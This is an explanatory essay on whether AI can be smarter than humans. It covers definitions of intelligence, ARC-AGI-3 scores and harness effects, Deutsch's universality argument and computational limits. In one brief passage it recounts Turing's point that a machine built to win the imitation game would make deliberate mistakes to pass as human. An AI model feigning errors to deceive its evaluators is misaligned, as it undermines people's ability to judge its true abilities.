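# Whether artificial systems can be smarter than humans, and what a human-level AI with full search-engine access would amount to

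## The claim and what it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines have outperformed people at particular tasks of this kind for decades, and no human chess player can now beat the best programs. People still disagree about whether a machine could be generally smarter than humans, or whether humans with good tools would always be able to match it. Doubters often argue that an AI learns from human writing, much of which is on the web, where anyone can search it. On this view, an AI as capable as a person, with a search engine attached, amounts to a person with a search engine, and most people already have a search engine. Others hold that nothing limits machine intelligence to anywhere near the human level.

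### Language models, agents and search

The systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which developers train to predict text. The network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. A training procedure goes through an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. To write, the network picks a probable fragment, adds it to the text and computes again. Developers then usually train the model by reward to answer questions and carry out tasks. People or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

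After training, the weights normally stay fixed. What the model has retained is spread across them. This knowledge has gaps, and it includes nothing written after the developers collected their text. A search engine can fill some of those gaps. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a search engine and acting on the results.

Suppose an AI agent with a search engine is given a hard chemistry question. A known ten-step synthesis makes a drug whose molecule comes in two mirror-image forms, only one of which works as a medicine. If a laboratory changes the solvent in step six, which form will it mostly get? The agent first outputs a query, perhaps the name of the reaction and the words "solvent effect". The program around the model sends that query to the search engine and adds the results, a list of titles and short extracts, to the model's input. The model picks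 a promising paper, and the program fetches the page and adds its text too. If the paper mentions a catalyst that the first query left out, the next query can include it. The loop continues until the model outputs an answer instead of another query. A chemist with a browser does much the same thing more slowly, but can also draw on laboratory experience.

A human-level AI is a system about as good as a competent adult at cognitive tasks in general, though it may be stronger or weaker on particular tasks. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the term for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and warns that the term has several variants. A stricter reading requires the system to reach the human standard in every ability, not only on the whole. Because machine abilities are uneven, a system that met this stricter standard would probably far exceed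 people in arithmetic and reading speed, and so would already be superhuman in several respects.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is similar. He required an intellect to be much smarter than even the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counted wisdom and dealing with other people as well as original work in science.

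### Three claims that people run together

The doubt about machines surpassing people contains at least three separate claims:

- The range claim: humans and AIs can in principle understand the same things.
- The search claim: a human with search can match any AI's performance. "Human with search" means a person who may use a search engine and the open web, but no AI that reasons for them.
- The assistance claim: a human with AI can match the AI. "Human with AI" means a person who may consult, direct or defer to an AI system.

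The solvent question shows how any one of these could hold while the other two fail. Suppose an AI working alone gets the answer right, and a chemist has one afternoon to do as well. She could master every idea in the solution with two years of study, so the range claim holds. But no web page covers this combination of solvent and catalyst, and after an afternoon of searching she has only a wrong guess. Access to the AI doesn't help her either, because she finds her own reasoning more convincing than its answer and overrules it.

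In a different version of the case, an old doctoral thesis, free online, has a table with the result, and she finds it in ten minutes and copies it out. The search claim then holds for this question. If the reason for the result also involves a concept that no human could ever take in, the range claim is false, even though she has the right answer. If she has the AI instead of the search engine and describes the reaction to it carelessly, she might get a wrong answer to a question that the AI would have answered correctly from the original wording. In that case, the assistance claim fails too.

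The last case removes the thesis but keeps the incomprehensible concept. This time she gives the AI the question word for word and hands in its answer unchanged. She gets the same score as the AI, although she could not have found the answer by searching and could never understand it.

A single question is enough to show that the three claims don't entail one another and that evidence for one may be no evidence for the next, but it can't establish a claim about performance in general.

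### Who holds what

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, makes the range claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that any limit in human hardware is one of speed or memory, and that people can add to both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the assistance claim. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity and deny that it is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects the comparison. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale.

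None of them defends the search claim in its general form. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, predicting that trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, will perform about as well as AI in two areas, forecasting and persuasion. Kelly counts search engines among the machines that already exceed us in one dimension, since no person can memorise every word on six billion web pages.

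On the other side, the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Before 2000, Bostrom made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, says humans are merely the first generally intelligent system that worked, and sees no reason to expect them to be near the best possible design. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks superintelligence might be only a few years away. In its scenario *AI 2027*, as the journalist Tom Quinn summarised it, companies first build AI at the level of human experts, then use it to automate AI research, and quickly reach vastly superhuman systems.

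Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Good compares the machine with any man however clever, and Bostrom compares it with the best human brains, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with a person who has the machine. Both sides could be right, because an AI could exceed every unaided human alive without exceeding the people using it. Deutsch and AISafety.info also disagree less than they seem to. Several of the advantages that AISafety.info lists for machines, such as sheer size and faster signals, are advantages in speed and memory that Deutsch grants and thinks people could acquire. They disagree about whether people could acquire them in practice, and whether machines would still have any advantage if people did. Kelly's disagreement with Bostrom is more basic, because if no common scale exists, "much smarter" has no plain meaning, whether the machine is compared with an unaided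 person or with one who has the machine.

### Turing, Good and Engelbart

The dispute is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Success in the game means parity with people. Turing noted that because a computer is more accurate than people at arithmetic, a machine built to win would have to make mistakes on purpose to avoid being identified.

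He then went through the objections. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought this feeling affected most people who considered the matter, perhaps intellectuals most of all, because they value the power of thinking and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument was too slight to need refuting, so he offered them consolation instead.

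He took the mathematical objection more seriously. Results by the logician Kurt Gödel, by Turing himself and by others show that any machine of the relevant kind will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. Some people inferred that the human mind must be superior because it can see the right answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human mind free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that someone who catches out a machine in this way has beaten only that machine, and that no one could beat all machines at once. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but then there might be "other machines cleverer again".

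An objection Ada Lovelace made in 1842 bears more closely on language models. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The complaint that an AI only gives back what people have written is a version of Lovelace's objection, and Turing's question still applies, since people also learn from what others have written. But his question doesn't settle whether machines and people get equally far beyond what they were taught.

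*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes how machines could themselves produce Turing's series of ever cleverer machines. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The paper's best-known sentence, which Gizmodo quotes in its account of Good, calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who repeat the sentence often drop that proviso.

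Good's paper grew out of talks, the first of which he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. That same month Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, completed *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart 1962), a report that instead proposed using computers to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness. In his main illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk", which redraws the hillside as he excavates it and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

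Engelbart sorted the means of augmentation into physical artifacts, language, methods and training, and treated the person together with all of these as one system. He held that the system had the amplified intelligence, while the person's native intelligence stayed the same. The assistance claim descends from this view, which makes the claim awkward to use as a defence of human superiority, because a high score for a human with AI belongs to the whole system and doesn't show how much the human contributed. Engelbart's architect contributed a great deal, because he decided what to do next and the clerk calculated and displayed on request. An agent that chooses its own next query takes over some of those decisions.

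### What a fair comparison must fix

Engelbart's list also shows that "a human with search" is underspecified. If only one side may search, the result mostly measures access. Even with equal access, the same search engine helps a trained librarian more than someone who has never had to look up a reaction, so a comparison has to state who the person is and how much practice they have had. The tool has also become harder to define, because large search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links. Researchers who want to test a human with search have to turn that feature off or acknowledge that they tested something else.

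Whether a person can match an AI can depend on time alone. Kelly answers arguments from universal computation by arguing that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. According to AISafety.info, signals travel millions of times faster in a digital computer than in a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines dominate chess because of their speed, but consider speed irrelevant in most areas of work. Whoever is right about most work, the claim that a person can match an AI means little without a time limit, such as an hour or ten years, because a chemist who would fail in one afternoon might succeed in two years.

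The comparison also depends on how many people and how many copies of the AI are included. AI Impacts observes that organised groups routinely outperform individuals, so comparing an AI with a chemistry department is different from comparing it with one chemist. The computing power used to train a model can also run many copies of it afterwards. Comparing one person with ten thousand copies would be unfair, as would comparing a whole department with a single copy. It would be more defensible to compare people and AI systems at equal cost or equal working hours, but these two methods would give very different answers, and neither is obviously right.

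The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam. In their view, this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law, because the exam relies heavily on memorised knowledge. They also admit that, in their own predictions, it is hard to decide how much allowance to make for familiar, minor human weaknesses, such as misjudging one's own certainty or running out of patience. For example, researchers comparing persuasion have to decide beforehand whether a win counts if the AI wins only because it never tires of the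 conversation.

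## What definitions of intelligence say about a level above humans

Even when researchers agree on the people, the time limit and the tasks, they still need a definition of intelligence to decide from the results who is smarter. Under some definitions, a machine could score far higher than any person, while under others human performance is the top mark, so a machine that went well past it would get the same score as one that only just reached it.

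### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They took informal definitions that experts had given and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is something like a game, in which each action leads to an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate. The sum, Υ, is the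 agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment. Every extra bit of program length halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If test-takers have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an answer of 58 would be marked wrong.

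A simplified example shows how the sum works, although real environments would need much longer programs. Suppose only three environments exist: a guessing game, a maze and a simulated market. The weights depend on the programming language, so the table gives them for two languages, A and B.

| Environment | Person's reward | Machine's reward | Weight in language A | Weight in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
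| Guessing game | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Maze | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) |
| Market | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) |

In language A, the person scores 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.60, and the machine scores 0.69 by the same calculation. An agent that collected all the available reward would score 0.875, so the machine is above the human level but below the maximum.

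In language B, the games and how each player plays them stay the same, but the programs for the maze and the market are two bits longer, so those games count for a quarter of what they did before. The person now scores 0.45 and the machine 0.43, so the person ranks as more intelligent only because the notation changed.

Legg and Hutter don't calculate Υ for a real person. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but point out that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. Still, scores above the human level must be possible, because someone with a human mind plus perfect memory and fast mental arithmetic could do everything we do and would earn more reward in environments that require long calculations.

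Υ depends heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played at the highest level but has a very low Υ, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

### AIXI and the choice of coding language

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, has the highest possible Υ. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains how it works. AIXI begins with every program that might be producing its environment. As observations and rewards come in, it eliminates the programs that would have produced something different. It gives simpler ones more weight among those that remain, then takes the action that would bring the most future reward on average across them.

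Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the exact value of Υ. To be sure you have found the shortest program for an environment, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those never finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. You can get closer to the true value by finding shorter programs, but you can't know when to stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. One option is to generate environments at random, weight them by program length and see how an agent does on the sample.

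The choice of coding language is a more serious problem because it affects the definition itself, not just the measurement. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages provably adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator from one language to the other. But two bits were enough to reverse the order in the toy case. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one language as right.

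*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that an unfavourable choice of language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. It also proves that any agent a computer could run, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the language suits it. For example, if the shortest programs in a language all describe worlds that reward whatever a particular stupid agent does, that agent will score close to the maximum.

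*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The weights then need some other justification, and people who care about different tasks will want different weights. Υ is therefore good evidence that a coherent definition of intelligence can leave a great deal of room above humans, but it is a much weaker way to decide whether a particular machine is smarter than humans.

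### Learning from little experience

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition on a different kind of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred. They now have equal skill, but by Chollet's definition the quick learner is more intelligent.

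Chollet thinks researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, on tasks within human experience. But he sees "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2020, *Human ≠ AGI*). A machine could exceed us by learning human tasks from less experience, or by learning tasks that people are bad at. One of Chollet's examples is finding the longest route through a set of points, instead of the shortest. People do worse at this than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

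The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built a test around his definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a collection of small video games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and each has several increasingly difficult levels.

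To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore describes the group, and a typical member of the public would probably fail some of them. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, which is harder to match than the median of everyone who tried.

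When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6), 0.40% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 0.20% (GPT-5.4). In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long conversations so the model could reuse its earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official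 harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

People who quote these scores often mix the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison uses a Provider Adapter score for GPT-6 Astra (99.9%) and a Standard score for GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%). TNW admits it made the same mistake. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move.

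The 99.9% score also doesn't show how far above the baseline the model was. The scoring rules cap the efficiency credit for each level at 1.15 times the human baseline, and the score for each game at 100%. An AI that finished every level in half as many actions as the human baseline would get the same total as one that only matched it. ARC Prize therefore went back to the action counts. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

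Here a machine exceeded the human level on a test that its designers meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, but there are good reasons not to read more into the result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the rules don't penalize thinking, so a model can compute for as long as it likes between moves. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they completed. At equal cost, the people would have done much better than the machine.

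Prior experience is a bigger difficulty for Chollet's definition, which requires us to allow for it. The action count shows how much experience the model needed within a game, but not how many similar puzzles it saw in training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model used the correct colour for each number without being told the code, which suggests that it had seen such puzzles before. ARC-AGI-3's private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which helps, but two players who take the same number of moves may still have had very different amounts of relevant experience. ARC Prize itself says that GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't establish that the model is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

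### IQ, g and the well-educated adult

Most people who call someone intelligent have something like IQ in mind, rather than computable environments or skill acquisition. The psychologist William Stern originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This never worked for adults, and modern tests instead rank people against a reference group and convert the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation that is usually 15 in the United States.

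An IQ score is a position within a population. A score of 145 means that about one person in 740 does better. On the same curve, fewer than one person in fifty billion would reach 200, so that score has no meaning in the current population. If a machine outperformed every person who ever took the test, we could rank it first, but we couldn't use the scale to measure how far ahead it was. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure of machines partly for this reason. They also point out that the tests rest on the assumption that the person has more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions, which may be false of a machine.

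The general factor, g, has a different limitation, which is that it comes from differences between people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single number for each person, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores in human data. Some psychologists think g reflects a real capacity in the brain, perhaps processing speed, while others think it is only a summary, like an average. On either view, if everyone became much better at every test by the same amount, the correlations between tests would not change.

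Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same method to language models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. But on a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by a single factor fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise models for reasoning. This suggests that machine abilities are becoming less uniform.

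The samples are tiny, however, with eight models behind the 92% and four behind the 64%, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Models also differ from people in a way that inflates the factor, because later models are better than early ones at everything. Even a perfect correlation among models wouldn't show where a person belonged in the ranking, because the tests that separate one model from another may not separate models from people.

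*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using a century of test results. The test scores an AI on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57.

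GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that good performance elsewhere can hide such gaps. They think attaching a search engine can hide them too, because it lets a model look up facts it can't reliably recall but doesn't enable it to learn from its own experience.

The scale stops at 100. A later model that solved famous open problems in mathematics would still get 10 for mathematics, the same as GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately because they wanted to measure human-level AI, and they define superintelligence separately. Still, anyone who reads the score as a measure of intelligence in general could easily conclude that progress will end at 100.

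The top mark is also a high standard, since it requires high proficiency in all ten areas, which most people with a degree don't have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so a system with great strengths and a few severe weaknesses doesn't meet it.

### Many dimensions, power and size

Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale applies to all these measures. In the toy case, the person was better at the guessing game and the machine was better in the maze and the market, so the choice of weights determined which one ranked higher. Yampolskiy similarly observes that people can't learn to speak animal "languages" and animals can't learn to play chess, so neither has all the abilities of the other.

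How much this matters depends on how closely abilities are correlated. If everyone who was ahead on one ability was ahead on all of them, it wouldn't matter which one you measured. In people the correlation is moderate, and in machines it might be weakening. So Kelly is right that a single number loses a lot of information, but it doesn't follow that "smarter" is meaningless.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, make fun of that inference. In the paper, dated April Fools' Day, they claim to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. One of their arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Another is that humans already have universal largeness, since they can always stand on a chair or put on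 a thick sweater. A third is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together.

The parody succeeds against the claim that having many measures makes comparison meaningless. Size has many measures too, and a container ship is larger than a person on all the usual ones. The parody also succeeds against the idea that a machine can't be superior because a person could work with it. A person on board adds a little to the total weight, but that has no bearing on whether the ship is larger than the person.

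The comparison with size is less successful as a guide to what machines are like. Measures of size mostly agree, because a thing that is much taller, wider and deeper than another also has more volume, but no such geometry links mental abilities. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans in one narrow dimension, and GPT-5 looks similarly uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The comparison also fails in the joke about combining human and machine, because adding a person always adds weight, but a person who overrules a better answer makes the result worse.

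The chair parody doesn't refute Deutsch either. It shows that "humans can be extended, so nothing can exceed them" is a bad argument, but not that his premises are false. He has a reason from the theory of computation to think human understanding has no fixed range, whereas nobody has a theory on which people can be any height.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose asking about power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. They argue that technology has made people today far more powerful than their distant ancestors, without much biological change. Their question is a sensible one for someone who wants to know what AI will do to the world, because a mediocre system in charge of a power grid could do far more than a brilliant one with no access to anything.

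But power depends on money, permission and position as well as ability. A chemist whose laboratory takes away her keys loses power but doesn't become worse at chemistry. Even if we agreed on how powerful an AI was, we would still have to ask whether it could outthink her. An army, a bank and a popular preacher are also powerful in different ways, so the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare applies equally to power.

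### At least as good on every task

Under a weaker relation that doesn't need a common scale, one system is smarter than another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Suppose the machine in the toy case improves at the guessing game from 0.7 to 0.8, matching the person's score. It is now at least as good as her in all three environments and better in two. As long as every environment has some weight, no choice of coding language can put the person ahead, because she no longer does better in any environment.

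This relation survives Kelly's objection, but we have to say which tasks are on the list. If the list contains every possible environment, the relation never holds between two agents that behave differently. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For the first twelve, he gives the player the note for saying yes, so any sensible player will say yes to the thirteenth. This time he shoots anyone who says yes. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. For any two agents that behave differently, someone could invent a similar game in which the worse one wins.

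Even AIXI doesn't outperform every other agent at every task. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter proved only that any agent that beats AIXI in one environment must do worse than it in another. Agents that start out knowing a lot about the Earth would do better here than AIXI, which couldn't be trusted to drive a car safely. So the list of tasks used to compare a system with humans should contain tasks that people care about, and it will be open to dispute.

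Once the tasks are listed, the relation gives definite answers in some cases. If the only task is winning at chess, the best programs are smarter than every human. If the list is the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, neither GPT-5 nor a well-educated adult is smarter than the other. On the levels of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra comes close to being smarter than the human baseline, but it did no better than the baseline on 4% of them, and the relation fails if it did worse on even one.

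This standard is so strict that hardly anyone is smarter than anyone else, since even a great physicist probably has a neighbour who speaks better Italian. Meeting it is sufficient for being smarter, because people who weight abilities differently should still agree, but it may not be necessary. The definition of superintelligence allows exceptions, requiring a large lead in nearly all cognitive domains. Someone then has to decide which exceptions are minor, and counting them isn't enough. A machine that excelled in nine of the ten abilities but couldn't store new memories would have only one weakness, but it would start each working day with no memory of the one before.

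## Whether anything fixes a ceiling near the human level

A ceiling would be a level of intelligence that no designer could get past, unlike a fault such as the inability to store new memories, which designers might one day repair. If a ceiling lay near the human level, machines might catch up with us but could never greatly surpass us. Deutsch argues that no machine could understand anything that people couldn't. Other writers ask why evolution stopped at the brain's present size and speed.

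### Deutsch's argument for equal range

Deutsch's case, which he sets out at the start of his interview with Patel, starts from the premise that brains are Turing-complete. This means that, given enough time and memory, they can run any program a computer can run. A cheap laptop has this property, and so does a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough patience. Deutsch immediately adds that nobody lives long enough to have every possible conversation, and that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe.

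If two machines can run the same programs, he continues, better hardware can only make one of them faster or give it more memory, and people can add both speed and memory to their own thinking. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or its technology, to think just as fast. An AI might seem as far above us as we are above ants, but more hardware would close whatever part of that gap comes from hardware.

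Deutsch argues that specialised hardware couldn't give some minds concepts that ours couldn't hold with added hardware, because specialised hardware is just another computer. He considers a person born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. Whatever that part does, it affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so with the device installed, the person could feel love.

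The argument works for AI even if, as some philosophers would say, a computed signal can't produce a real feeling such as love. An AI already runs on a computer, so a device that computes the same thing is certainly possible.

There is a bigger gap between running a program and understanding it. A clerk who knows nothing about chess could, given many lifetimes, work through a chess program by hand and produce a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. Being Turing-complete lets people reproduce a machine's answers, but Deutsch claims that people can also create any explanation, which is what he means by universality. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that a reality only superior minds could explain would be no better than a supernatural one. Scientists would not welcome such a reality, but the world could be perfectly orderly and still contain patterns too intricate for a human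 mind to grasp.

### Rees's doubt and Patel's objections

The cosmologist Martin Rees disagrees with Deutsch's claim that people can add what they lack. He thinks there may be concepts about key aspects of reality that human brains "(even computer-aided) can't grasp". Scientific American reported his warning that science "will hit the buffers at some point". He said scientists might finish with some areas, such as atomic physics. More worryingly, they might reach the limits of the brain and be as unaware of some crucial concept as a monkey is of Darwinism.

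Neither man can settle the matter with an example, because nobody can name a concept that no human can grasp, and the concepts we have already understood don't show that we could understand every other one. The nearest thing to a test is whether people can learn ideas that machines found first, as chess grandmasters have done with some ideas from a chess program. Each success supports Deutsch's view, but only for the idea that was learned.

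A proof can also be too long for a person to understand, even when every concept in it is familiar. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to prove that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, at least one trio with a² + b² = c² will be all one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take a person roughly 250,000 years to read without a break. Deutsch would rightly call this a limit of speed and memory, but it still stops anyone who can't add more of either.

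Patel objects that people don't seem to all have the same range. He cites an American literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of people scored at the lowest level, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can impose a hardware limit. But he thinks that when a quarter of the population has a difficulty, the cause must be software, meaning the knowledge and habits people have acquired. He gives language learning as an example. Someone he knows of would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, whereas Deutsch's relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

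Patel then says that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggests an unmeasured cause. For example, adults might respond to some trait that twins share, and IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Patel finds it odd that separate families would all react to a trait that no researcher has identified. Patel's argument is stronger, because an appeal to unknown causes could explain away almost any result.

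Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, though, because it allows brains to differ in speed and memory. The twin evidence does cast doubt on his separate claim that people who can't read a driving licence could learn quantum computing if their culture and wishes were different. That matters more when comparing an AI with a real person, who has to manage with the brain she has.

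### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Computability theory is about which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory, while complexity theory deals with how much time and memory a problem takes as it gets bigger. Deutsch's argument is about computability, but any real contest between a person and a machine depends on complexity.

Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. The obvious method is to try every route, but with 40 cities there are about 10⁴⁶ of them. The Held–Karp method, from 1962, avoids a lot of repeated work. Suppose a trip starts in London, covers Paris and Rome in some order, and reaches Vienna. The shortest route for that part is the same wherever the salesman goes next, so the method works it out once and reuses it. For n cities, this takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps.

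For 40 cities, that comes to 40² × 2⁴⁰, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second needs 20 days. In the same 20 days, a computer a million times faster can do 1.8 × 10²¹ steps, which is enough for 58 cities (9.7 × 10²⁰) but not for 59 (2.0 × 10²¹). A million is about 2²⁰, and each extra city slightly more than doubles the work, so the speed-up adds only 18 cities. The faster computer would also need nearly 400,000 times as much memory, because the method stores about n·2ⁿ intermediate results.

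The table gives the largest number of cities each method can handle in the 20 days. For the method that tries every route, each complete route counts as one step.

| Method | Original computer | Computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every route | 18 | 23 |
| Held–Karp | 40 | 58 |

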